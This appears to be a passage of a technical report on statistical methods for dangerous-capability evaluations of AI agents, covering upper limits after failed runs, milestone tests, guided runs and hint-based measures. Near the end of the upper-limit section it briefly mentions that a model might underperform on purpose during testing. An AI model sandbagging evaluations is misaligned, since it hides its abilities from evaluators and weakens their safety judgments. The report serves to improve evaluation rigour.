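In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each task its own beta distribution, and the software next runs the task where another result would reduce the uncertainty most. On two small sets of 15 and 27 agent tasks, this method took 43% to 44% fewer runs than splitting runs evenly across tasks to estimate how many tasks had a success rate above a chosen threshold. The credible intervals remain valid for an evaluator who accepts the prior, even though earlier results determine which task runs next.

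A hierarchical model offers a compromise called partial pooling. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses a beta-binomial version, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a single beta distribution with parameters α and β. Data from all the tasks help determine α and β. The estimated success rate for a task with k passes in n attempts is then (α + k)/(α + β + n), as if the other tasks had contributed α + β extra attempts.

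For the five tasks, a simple way to find α and β is to match the spread of the results (worked calculation):

- The five shares average 0.30 and have a variance of 0.075. If every task had a true rate of 0.30, the variance would be 0.3 × 0.7/10 = 0.021.
- The ratio, 3.57, is a design effect of 1 + 9ρ, so ρ is 0.286.
- In this model ρ equals 1/(α + β + 1), so α + β is 2.5. The average of 0.30 then gives α = 0.75 and β = 1.75.
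- The estimates become 0.06, 0.14, 0.30, 0.38 and 0.62, instead of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7.

Pooling makes the estimate for the task with no passes slightly more precise. Its 95% credible interval ends at 0.24, compared with 0.28 when the task is analyzed separately with a uniform prior. The improvement would be larger if the tasks were more alike. Pooling also has a drawback when one task is the main concern, because it lowers the estimate for the task at which the agent is unusually good.

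The interval of 0.24 is calculated as if α and β were known, but five tasks provide little information about them. If the shares are roughly normal, their spread is compatible with any value of α + β from near 0 to about 31. As α + β increases over that range, the estimate for the task with seven passes falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and the estimate for the task with none rises from 0 to 0.23 (worked calculation). The prior on α and β determines where in these ranges the estimates fall.

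A prior that suits large benchmarks can be a bad choice for small trials. In their main analysis of image tasks with far more test items, Longjohn and colleagues gave α and β exponential priors with a mean of 10,000 each. Under these priors, the chance that α + β is below 31 is about one in 200,000. Using them for the five tasks would put every estimate close to 30%, even for the task the agent never passed (worked calculation).

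A simulation by Longjohn and colleagues shows that the prior can determine which model wins. Two models each answered 200 questions on one task, 10,000 on a second and 20,000 on a third. They tied on the two larger tasks, but on the smallest, model B got 115 right and model A got 100. A bootstrap interval for A's score minus B's ran from −0.059 to 0.0097, which includes zero. A hierarchical model gave −0.021 to −0.003, which correctly favoured B. But its priors already put B at 52.5% and A at 50%, and they carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task. If the two priors had been swapped, the same answers would have given an interval from just above zero to about 0.02, which favours A (worked calculation).

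Similarly, a hierarchical model can produce an interval from three runs by one expert only if the evaluator supplies σ_E. If σ_R is known to be 2 bits, the margin is 3.0 bits when σ_E is assumed to be 1 bit and 6.3 bits when it is assumed to be 3 bits (worked calculation). The three runs provide no evidence about which assumption is better.

Data from other tasks can help if the same experts guide several of them. Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds on each of nine benchmarks, too few to estimate scaffold effects precisely within one benchmark, so they fitted a joint model to all nine. They warn that priors cannot separate effects that the data never connect. For example, if each expert guides a different task, a low score could come from a strict expert or a hard task. If three experts each guide the same three tasks, the nine runs show how both the experts and the tasks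 differ, although three of each is still very few.

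## What upper limit can be set when every unaided attempt fails?

If an agent fails all n unaided runs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the agent's end-to-end success rate is below about 3/n. A hundred failures give an upper limit of about 3%. Guided runs can't lower this limit, and milestone tests can lower it only under assumptions that the tests don't check.

Evaluators call in an expert only after the agent has failed alone, and a developer who wants to release the model then has to argue that it can't do the dangerous task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for hacking, based on the model's poor performance on test tasks. The strength of that evidence depends on how low an upper limit the failures support.

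### Three divided by the number of failures

At a true success rate of p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to the accepted risk of error, α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for zero successes. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about ln(1/α)/n. At 95% confidence, α is 5% and ln(1/α) is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". At 97.5% confidence, the limit is about 3.7/n.

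| Failed runs | 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

The upper limit falls slowly as failed attempts accumulate. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a 2024 blog post on the ten-task comparison, calls for methods that could reliably assign success rates as low as one in ten million. Supporting an upper limit that low would take about 30 million failed runs if they were the only evidence (worked calculation).

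### Risk over many attempts

The upper limit applies to the success rate of a single run, but someone misusing an agent can try again. After n failures, the 95% upper limit p is the rate at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 5%. If the true rate is p, another n runs have a 95% chance of including at least one success. A hundred failures therefore don't rule out a rate at which the next hundred runs would very likely include a success.

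If all n unaided attempts fail, the chance of at least one success in m further independent runs could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(m/n), at 95% confidence. Keeping this upper limit below 1% requires about 298 failed attempts for each future run, or nearly 30,000 for 100 future runs (worked calculations).

Forecasting from a fitted curve is an alternative only when some runs succeed, because an evaluator who has seen only failures has no curve to fit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) examines how to predict a model's behaviour over a massive number of attempts from a much smaller sample, and finds that statistical flaws in the standard ways of fitting such curves make the predictions less accurate.

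The limit also holds only for runs of the tested length and cost. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a score at one fixed budget is less useful when agents keep improving with larger budgets. An agent that fails 100 runs of 30 messages each might succeed in 5% of runs with 300 messages.

### Why a guided run can't lower the limit

A guided run measures the agent's success rate only along the path the expert follows. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by two routes. It succeeds by the route the expert has in mind once in 10,000 unaided runs, and by a route the expert has never considered once in 100. Its total success rate is about 1%, so there is a 36% chance that 100 unaided runs would all fail. If the expert rejects every completion that starts down the second route, sampling thousands of completions per step would only narrow the interval around one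 in 10,000 (worked calculation).

A failed guided run doesn't help set an upper limit either, because it shows only that one expert got stuck on one path. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* concludes that, of the methods it covers, only end-to-end runs can provide a reliable upper limit on realistic tasks.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) builds a similar asymmetry into a mathematical model of testing. Its estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects, so it can be too low but not too high. If tests detect danger at a constant rate r per unit of severity, the chance that the estimate is more than d units too low is e^(−rd). At r = 3, the estimate is more than one unit too low about 5% of the time, because e^(−3) is about 0.05, which is also why three divided by n works for failed runs (worked calculation).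 However, an evaluator knows how many runs failed but usually has little idea of r.

### Bracketing the rate

An evaluator can use the unaided failures to set an upper limit on the success rate, and the model's probability of writing one known solution to set a lower limit. That probability is a lower limit because other solutions can only add to the success rate. It has no sampling error if the evaluator calculates it at the agent's own sampling settings and the tools always give the same outputs.

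The transcript of a successful guided run should give a much higher lower bound than a human-written solution, because the model wrote it. The expert's choices do not appear in the text, so an unaided agent could produce the same transcript.

Guided runs with random continuation give another lower limit, because their scores average no more than the end-to-end success rate. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 40 times its average at most 2.5% of the time. Dividing the score by 40 therefore gives a 97.5% lower limit on the success rate, even from a single run and whatever the distribution of the scores.

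These worked calculations show the bracket after 100 unaided failures:

| Source of the lower limit | Lower limit | Upper limit | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solution, 1,000 tokens with probability 0.9 each | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 3.0% | about 10⁴⁴ |
| Successful guided run, 1,000 tokens with probability 0.99 each | 0.004% | 3.0% | about 700 |
| One guided run with random continuation and a score of 0.2% | 0.005% | 3.6% | about 700 |

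Each bracket has at least 95% coverage. The upper limit in the last row is higher because the 5% risk of error is shared between both ends.

The second row depends on the transcript being short. At 10,000 tokens, which is not long for an agent, the lower bound falls to about 10⁻⁴⁴ even if the model assigns each token a probability of 0.99. The last row avoids this problem because the expert's counts don't depend on the exact wording.

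A bracket settles a safety question only if the agreed threshold lies outside it. A 1% threshold lies inside all three brackets, so none of them settles the question. The evaluator would need 299 failures instead of 100 to bring the 95% upper limit below 1% (worked calculation).

### Forty failures at four milestones

Milestone tests seem to allow a far lower limit than whole-task tests. In DeepMind's 2024 evaluations, one task had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. DeepMind's Bayesian method, with a uniform prior on each milestone, gave a 97.5% upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in one complete trial. Ten failures on the whole task would have given a limit of 31%.

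In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed this record to find out how many attempts it could cover if the total risk of completing the task had to stay below 1%. An attempt here is one try at one milestone. Their calculation starts from the success rates that the forty failures leave open:

1. If the success rates at the four milestones are p₁ to p₄, all forty attempts fail with probability (1 − p₁)¹⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰ × (1 − p₃)¹⁰ × (1 − p₄)¹⁰.
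2. They keep every set of rates for which this probability is at least 2.5%.
3. The product of the four rates is highest when all four are equal. Then (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.088.

The highest product is therefore 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600 (worked calculation from the unrounded rate). The number of attempts it covers depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails:

| What a failure erases | Attempts covered at a total risk below 1% |
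|---|---|
| All progress | 169 by formula, 185 by computer search |
| Progress since a checkpoint after the second milestone | 20 (worked calculation from their formula) |
| Nothing | 10 |

If a failure erases all progress, the agent has to pass four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a streak can end at any of B − 3 points, from the fourth attempt to the last. The risk is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays just below 1% up to B = 169. This formula slightly overstates the risk, because a streak can start only at the first milestone and tries that fail after passing it use up extra attempts. A computer search over all the remaining sets of rates showed that the risk is still below 1% at 185 attempts but can exceed 1% at 186.

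If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough. At a rate of 0.088, the chance of at least four successes is 0.82% in ten attempts and 1.20% in eleven (worked calculation).

Ten attempts, or only two or three per milestone, is probably the more relevant figure for many kinds of misuse, because a rented server remains available after the next step fails, and a user can save a copy of the machine after each milestone, as an evaluator does.

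More testing also helps much less when the agent keeps its progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give these figures for four milestones, using the formula for the middle column:

| Failures at each milestone | Attempts covered if a failure erases everything | Attempts covered if it erases nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failures roughly halves the upper limit on the success rate at each milestone. This divides the product of the four limits by about 16, but if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it only doubles the number of attempts the agent can make before it is likely to have passed all four. Showing that the agent is unlikely to pass all four within 1,000 attempts takes 64 failures in total if each failure erases all progress, but about 4,500 if progress is kept (worked calculation).

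The limit of 1 in 16,600 also requires the evaluator to decide before testing to report a limit only if every attempt fails. Suppose the evaluator had instead planned to report a Buehler limit whatever the results, ranking them by the product of the observed pass rates. Every result with no passes on at least one milestone would then tie for last place. An agent that always passes three milestones and passes the fourth 31% of the time produces such a result 2.5% of the time, so the upper limit for the same forty failures could be no lower than 31% (worked calculation), which is about 5,000 times higher.

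### Prepared states may not match real ones

The certified budgets depend on the assumption that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use never exceeds its chance from the prepared starting state, whatever has happened before, including anything the agent has learned or saved along the way. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that milestone tests don't check it. The model also excludes skipped milestones and other routes to the goal.

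A modest mismatch can produce a large error because the errors at each milestone multiply. Suppose that when an agent reaches the second milestone unaided, it has written notes that triple its chance of passing each of the last three. The success rate for a complete trial is then up to 27 times as high, or 1 in 615 instead of 1 in 16,600. Over 166 complete trials, the number that the reanalysis certifies at 1% risk, the risk of at least one success would be as high as 24% (worked calculation). The choice of starting states had a large effect on the agent script task in the 2024 comparison.

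### A shared hidden cause of success

Multiplying the success rates also gives the wrong answer if one hidden cause determines success at every milestone. Suppose the agent chooses an approach at the start of each run, and 8.8% of the time that approach gets it through every milestone. With any other approach, it fails whichever milestone it starts from. Each milestone then has a success rate of 8.8%, and forty separate attempts at it all fail 2.5% of the time. The product of the four rates is still 1 in 16,600, but the agent completes the whole task in 8.8% of runs (worked calculation, based on a two-milestone example by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues).

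A 2020 result by Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo on testing software components gives an upper limit without assuming independence. For forty failures spread over four milestones, this limit is ln(40)/40, or 9.2% (worked calculation). That is about 1,500 times the limit from multiplication, and no lower than the limit from forty failed runs of the whole task.

Dependence between repeated runs of the whole task has the opposite effect. If the agent settled on one approach for all its future runs, the chance of at least one success in 100 runs would stay at 8.8%, compared with 99.99% if it chose afresh each time (worked calculation).

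A hidden problem, such as a wrong tool setting, can also make every test run fail, in which case forty failures carry no more information than one. Goemans and colleagues therefore require separate evidence that the evaluators brought out the model's full abilities, for example by improving its prompts, giving it better tools and training it on examples of the task. They also consider whether a model might underperform on purpose. The limits above don't account for hidden problems or deliberate underperformance.

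### Official guidance on stated uncertainty

Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative standard of acceptable risk because they think a numerical one would suggest more rigour than current evaluations can provide. Official guidance does ask for numerical measures of uncertainty, but for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents, including how to analyse and report results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft recommends stating uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors. NIST's *New Report*, which presents a companion guide to statistical models, cautions that common ways of reporting benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

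The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from several countries, published joint guidance in July 2026 titled *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators to choose enough test items and trials for adequate statistical power within their budget. It does not cover how to interpret results or test agents, and for agent tests it refers readers to the NIST draft and other sources. The NIST draft and the joint guidance both deal with automated evaluations, so neither covers trials in which an expert chooses the agent's messages.

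## Do other measures of human help come with intervals?

Some measures of human help do. If an evaluator chooses the agent's help in advance or assigns it at random, they can repeat the trial, and the results have an interval. That interval usually describes the benefit of the help, and only some of these designs also estimate the end-to-end success rate.

### A written hint on five seeds

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) measures how much a one-page hint helps an agent run a small project. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, directs two simulated workers in Cairo over chat. It has 7,000 Egyptian pounds and two shifts to deliver as many USB desk lamps as it can. A second instance of the model simulates the workers, shops and traffic, using records of a real attempt in which GPT-6.1 Sol directed two people, who built two lamps. The hint is written as notes from a previous manager and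 explains where to buy parts, who can wire them and what went wrong before.

Each of five seeds sets up a slightly different city, for example with different stock in some of the shops. The agent ran once with the hint and once without it on every seed:

| Seed | Lamps with the hint | Lamps without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 13 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
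| 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Average | 9.2 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 7.4 to 11.2 | 0 to 2.6 | 6.6 to 10.2 |

Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few runs. The five differences have a standard deviation of 2.39, so the t-interval is 8.2 ± 2.776 × 2.39/√5, or 5.2 to 11.2 (worked calculation). This is about 1.6 times as wide as the bootstrap interval, but still far from zero.

Ahmed and Khalil also pooled this round with two earlier ones, which ran the same seeds on older versions of the simulator. They resampled whole seeds, keeping each seed's three rounds together. The hint added 8.5 lamps on average, with an interval of 6.9 to 10.1. That interval is 3.2 lamps wide, compared with 3.6 for the final round alone, so the extra rounds added little precision.

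Five seeds are enough to detect an effect this large, but not a small one. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent for three rounds, the hint added 0.0, 4.6 and 2.6 lamps. The first and third intervals included zero, and the average over the three rounds was 2.4 (0.3 to 4.4). Ahmed and Khalil had revised the hint around GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes and held no seeds back for a final test, so the hint may help that model more than others, a possibility the interval doesn't account for.

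The runs without the hint estimate unaided performance directly, and the runs with it only show the benefit of the hint. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If success means delivering nine lamps, as a reference plan does, the agent succeeded in none of five runs without the hint and three of five with it. The 95% upper limit on the unaided rate is 45%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the hinted rate is 15% to 95% (worked calculations).

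### Why the expert can't choose when to help

An expert who decides freely will tend to help most when a run is going badly, which mixes up the effect of the help with the difficulty of the run. Suppose half of all runs start well and succeed 70% of the time without help, while the other half start badly and succeed 10% of the time. Help adds 20 percentage points to either kind. The worked calculation is:

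- If the expert helps only the runs that start badly, helped runs succeed 30% of the time and the others 70%. Help appears to lower the success rate by 40 points, and more runs only narrow the interval around that wrong figure.
- If a coin decides, helped runs succeed (90% + 30%)/2 = 60% of the time and the others (70% + 10%)/2 = 40%. The difference is 20 points, which is correct.

Expert best-of-N has the further problem that every run gets help, so there is no unaided group for comparison.

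With pairing, as with random assignment, difficult conditions affect both groups equally. Pairing can also make the comparison more precise. In the lamp trials, the standard error of the difference is 1.07 with pairing and would be 1.36 if the ten runs had used ten unrelated seeds with the same spread (worked calculation).

Even many pairs can leave a small effect uncertain. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) compared an agent's results on 165 website tasks with and without a written guide. The agent solved 20 tasks only with the guide and 14 only without it, for a net gain of six. The worked calculation for a paired interval is:

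- The gain is 6/165 = 3.6 percentage points.
- The standard error is √(34 − 6²/165)/165 = 3.5 points.
- The 95% interval runs from −3.3 to 10.5 points, so the guide may not help at all.

### From hinted success to unaided success

Under some conditions, hinted runs can also provide an estimate of the unaided success rate. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound on it:

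p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ).

Here p_h is the success rate with the hint, and ρ is the hint reliance. For each successful hinted run, the software takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the run's probability with the hint to its probability without it, and ρ is the average of these logarithms. If a model would write its successful answers almost as often without the hint, ρ is close to zero and the bound is close to p_h.

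The same two probabilities also give an unbiased estimate through importance sampling. Unlike an expert's choices, a fixed hint only adds text to the prompt, so the evaluator can calculate the correct weight from the model's token probabilities. Suppose one of three hinted runs fails and counts as zero, while the other two succeed with log ratios of 4 and 7 and count as e⁻⁴ and e⁻⁷. The estimate is (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁷ + 0)/3, or 0.6%, while the formula from Xia and colleagues gives 2/3 × e^(−5.5), or 0.3% (worked calculation).

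This is unlikely to work for long agent runs. If the hint raises the log probability of each token by only 0.01 on average, the log ratio for a run of 10,000 tokens is 100, and the run's weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³ (worked calculation). A small batch would then probably give an estimate far too low. Xia and colleagues used hint reliance to train small models on maths problems, not to estimate success rates.

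### The smallest amount of help that is enough

Another kind of measure is the least help an agent needs to reach a target success rate. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines one such measure, the minimum hint rate, for agents that research questions on the web. The evaluator reveals the first part of a known solution, and the minimum hint rate is the smallest share of the solution that brings the agent's success rate to 90%, measured over ten runs.

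The minimum hint rate measures how much help an agent needs. On 50 hard tasks, three agents had average rates of 0.22, 0.28 and 0.35. Without help, they solved 4%, 2% and 4% of the tasks, or only one or two tasks each. The agents with the lowest and highest hint rates had the same unaided success rate, so the hint rate can't substitute for it.

Chen and colleagues published the averages without intervals, although they could have calculated them from the spread across the 50 tasks. If the standard deviation across tasks were 0.2, the margin of error would be 2.01 × 0.2/√50, or about 0.06 (worked calculation).

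*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a similar procedure, assisted evaluation. The agent first works alone. If it misses the target, a user becomes more involved each round, first approving or rejecting its actions and then giving advice, until the agent reaches the target. The result is one of five autonomy levels. Only the first round estimates unaided success. The paper does not specify a number of runs or an interval. The help also varies within a level because the user responds to the agent's requests.

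Raising the help until the agent passes tends to give too low a threshold, because each level is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs at each level and stops at the first level with nine or more successes. If the agent's true success rates at the first three levels are 60%, 70% and 80%, its chances of passing are 4.6%, 14.9% and 37.6%. The chance of stopping before the true rate reaches 90% is 1 − 0.954 × 0.851 × 0.624, or 49%. Ten runs are also too few to confirm a rate of 90%. Even if every run succeeds, the one-sided 95% lower limit doesn't exceed 90% until the 29th run (worked calculations).

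### An interval for a threshold

A better approach is to run the agent at several fixed levels of help and fit a curve to all the results. Drug researchers do this to find the dose at which a given share of patients respond. *Confidence intervals in general regression models that utilize uncertain prior information* (2020) sets out the usual logistic model, with the logarithm of the dose as x. For hints, x can be the share of the solution revealed:

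ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx.

At p = 90% the left side is ln 9 = 2.197, so the threshold is (2.197 − a)/b.

Suppose an agent makes ten runs at each of five levels (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the solution) and succeeds 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 times. The best fit is a = −3.56 and b = 7.11, so the threshold is 5.75/7.11 = 0.81. There are several ways to calculate an interval (worked calculations):

| Method | How it works | 95% interval for the threshold |
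|---|---|---|
| Delta method | Approximates the ratio by a straight line and adds a symmetric margin | 61% to 101% |
| Fieller's method | Keeps every x at which a + bx is within 1.96 standard errors of 2.197 | 66% to 117% |
| Profile likelihood | Keeps every threshold that some logistic curve fits almost as well as the best curve does | 65% to 108% |

All three upper limits are above 100%, so fifty runs can't rule out that the agent would fall short of 90% even with the complete solution.

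The delta method is the simplest, but its intervals can be badly wrong when the uncertainty is lopsided. In a simulation in *What Did Fisher Mean by An Estimate?* (2008), a symmetric 95% interval for a different quantity contained the true value 83.7% of the time, compared with 93.8% for a profile likelihood interval. The symmetric interval often missed because its upper limit was too low.

With three runs per level, the delta margin would grow from 20 to about 36 percentage points. The software also can't calculate a standard error if every run fails at 25% and below and every run succeeds at 50% and above, because the best-fitting curve is then infinitely steep. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 155 runs per level, or nearly 800 in total (worked calculations).

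The curve's height at zero help also estimates the unaided success rate. In the example, this estimate is 2.8%, with an interval of 0.4% to 17%. The ten unaided runs all failed, and on their own they give an interval of 0% to 31% (worked calculations). The curve gives a narrower interval only because it assumes that success rises with help in a particular way.

Real agents often don't follow such a curve. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o human-written hints on two hard office tasks and scored its progress from 0 to 1. On an advertising plan, it scored 0.31 without a hint, 0.62 with the right data, 0.85 with the right algorithm and 1.00 with both. The data and algorithm hints differ in kind, not amount. On an event plan, the first hint raised the score from 0.17 to 0.72, and two hints with more detail left it there. If a success rate levelled off in the same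 way, no tested hint would bring it to a 90% target.

More help can even lower success rates. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), only 25–32% of problems fit the pattern where a model that succeeded with some of the reasoning steps also succeeded whenever it saw more. Random variation between attempts may partly explain this low share. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested a general hint and a worked example on the same 116 situations. The hint and example together raised one agent's success rate from 41.7% without help to 58.3%, but lowered another's from 89.7% to 85.3%. In *Sanzaru* (2026), none of three increasingly specific hints improved GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on team puzzles.

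An evaluator who doesn't trust the curve can report a separate interval at each level of help. *VLAConf* (2026) does this for robots that may ask for help. When the robot received help in 10% of 300 trials, it succeeded 94.7% of the time (interval 92.3% to 97.0%). This doesn't measure unaided success.

### Random interventions within a run

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise help at each decision instead of once per run. In their customer-service test, whenever the agent proposes a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the software randomly chooses, with equal odds, whether to let the call go ahead or send it to a reviewer. The reviewer can approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

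The data support estimates of three effects on the final result:

- the effect of a review at one kind of decision while later reviews remain random
- the effect of the same review with no reviews afterwards
- the gain from always reviewing one kind of decision, compared with never reviewing anything.

The simplest estimate of the first effect is the success rate after a review minus the success rate without one. Sawarni and colleagues make this estimate more precise with a model that predicts the outcome, and poor predictions don't bias it because the probability of a review is known. Estimating the other two effects requires a further assumption about how the benefit of a review depends on the run's history. All the intervals treat whole runs as the independent observations.

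In 3,096 runs of simulated phone tasks, reviewing calls that create a timestamp raised the score by 6.9 points out of 100 (1.2 to 12.6). The average effect across all time and calculation tools was only 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8). Sawarni and colleagues reported 49 groups of decisions, so we would expect two or three of the 95% intervals for any one effect to miss the true value even if the method works perfectly (0.05 × 49 = 2.45).

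The reviewer in these tests was a language model, GPT-6 Luna, but a human expert could take its place. Only the timing of the expert's help would be random, and the expert would decide what to do. The interval would then describe the average effect of that expert's help. It would be very wide in a small trial. With twenty runs, one random choice in each and a success rate of about 50%, the margin is about 47 percentage points (worked calculation).

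The method can also estimate unaided success by subtracting the estimated effect of every review from the results. This estimate depends on the assumption about how those effects vary. To check the third effect, Sawarni and colleagues ran nine review policies directly, with 456 runs each. The directly measured gain fell within the model-based interval for eight of them.

Without that assumption, only runs that happen to receive no review provide evidence about unaided success. If each run has ten decisions, one run in 1,024 receives no review, or about two of the 2,280 runs in the customer-service test. Lowering the chance of a review to 10% per decision would leave 35% of runs unaided (0.9¹⁰) but provide less data on the effect of reviews (worked calculations).

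Subtraction is also too imprecise to measure rare successes. If half of 2,280 runs succeed with occasional help, the overall success rate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, before including any uncertainty about the effects of the reviews (worked calculation). An unaided success rate of one in a thousand would therefore be indistinguishable from zero.
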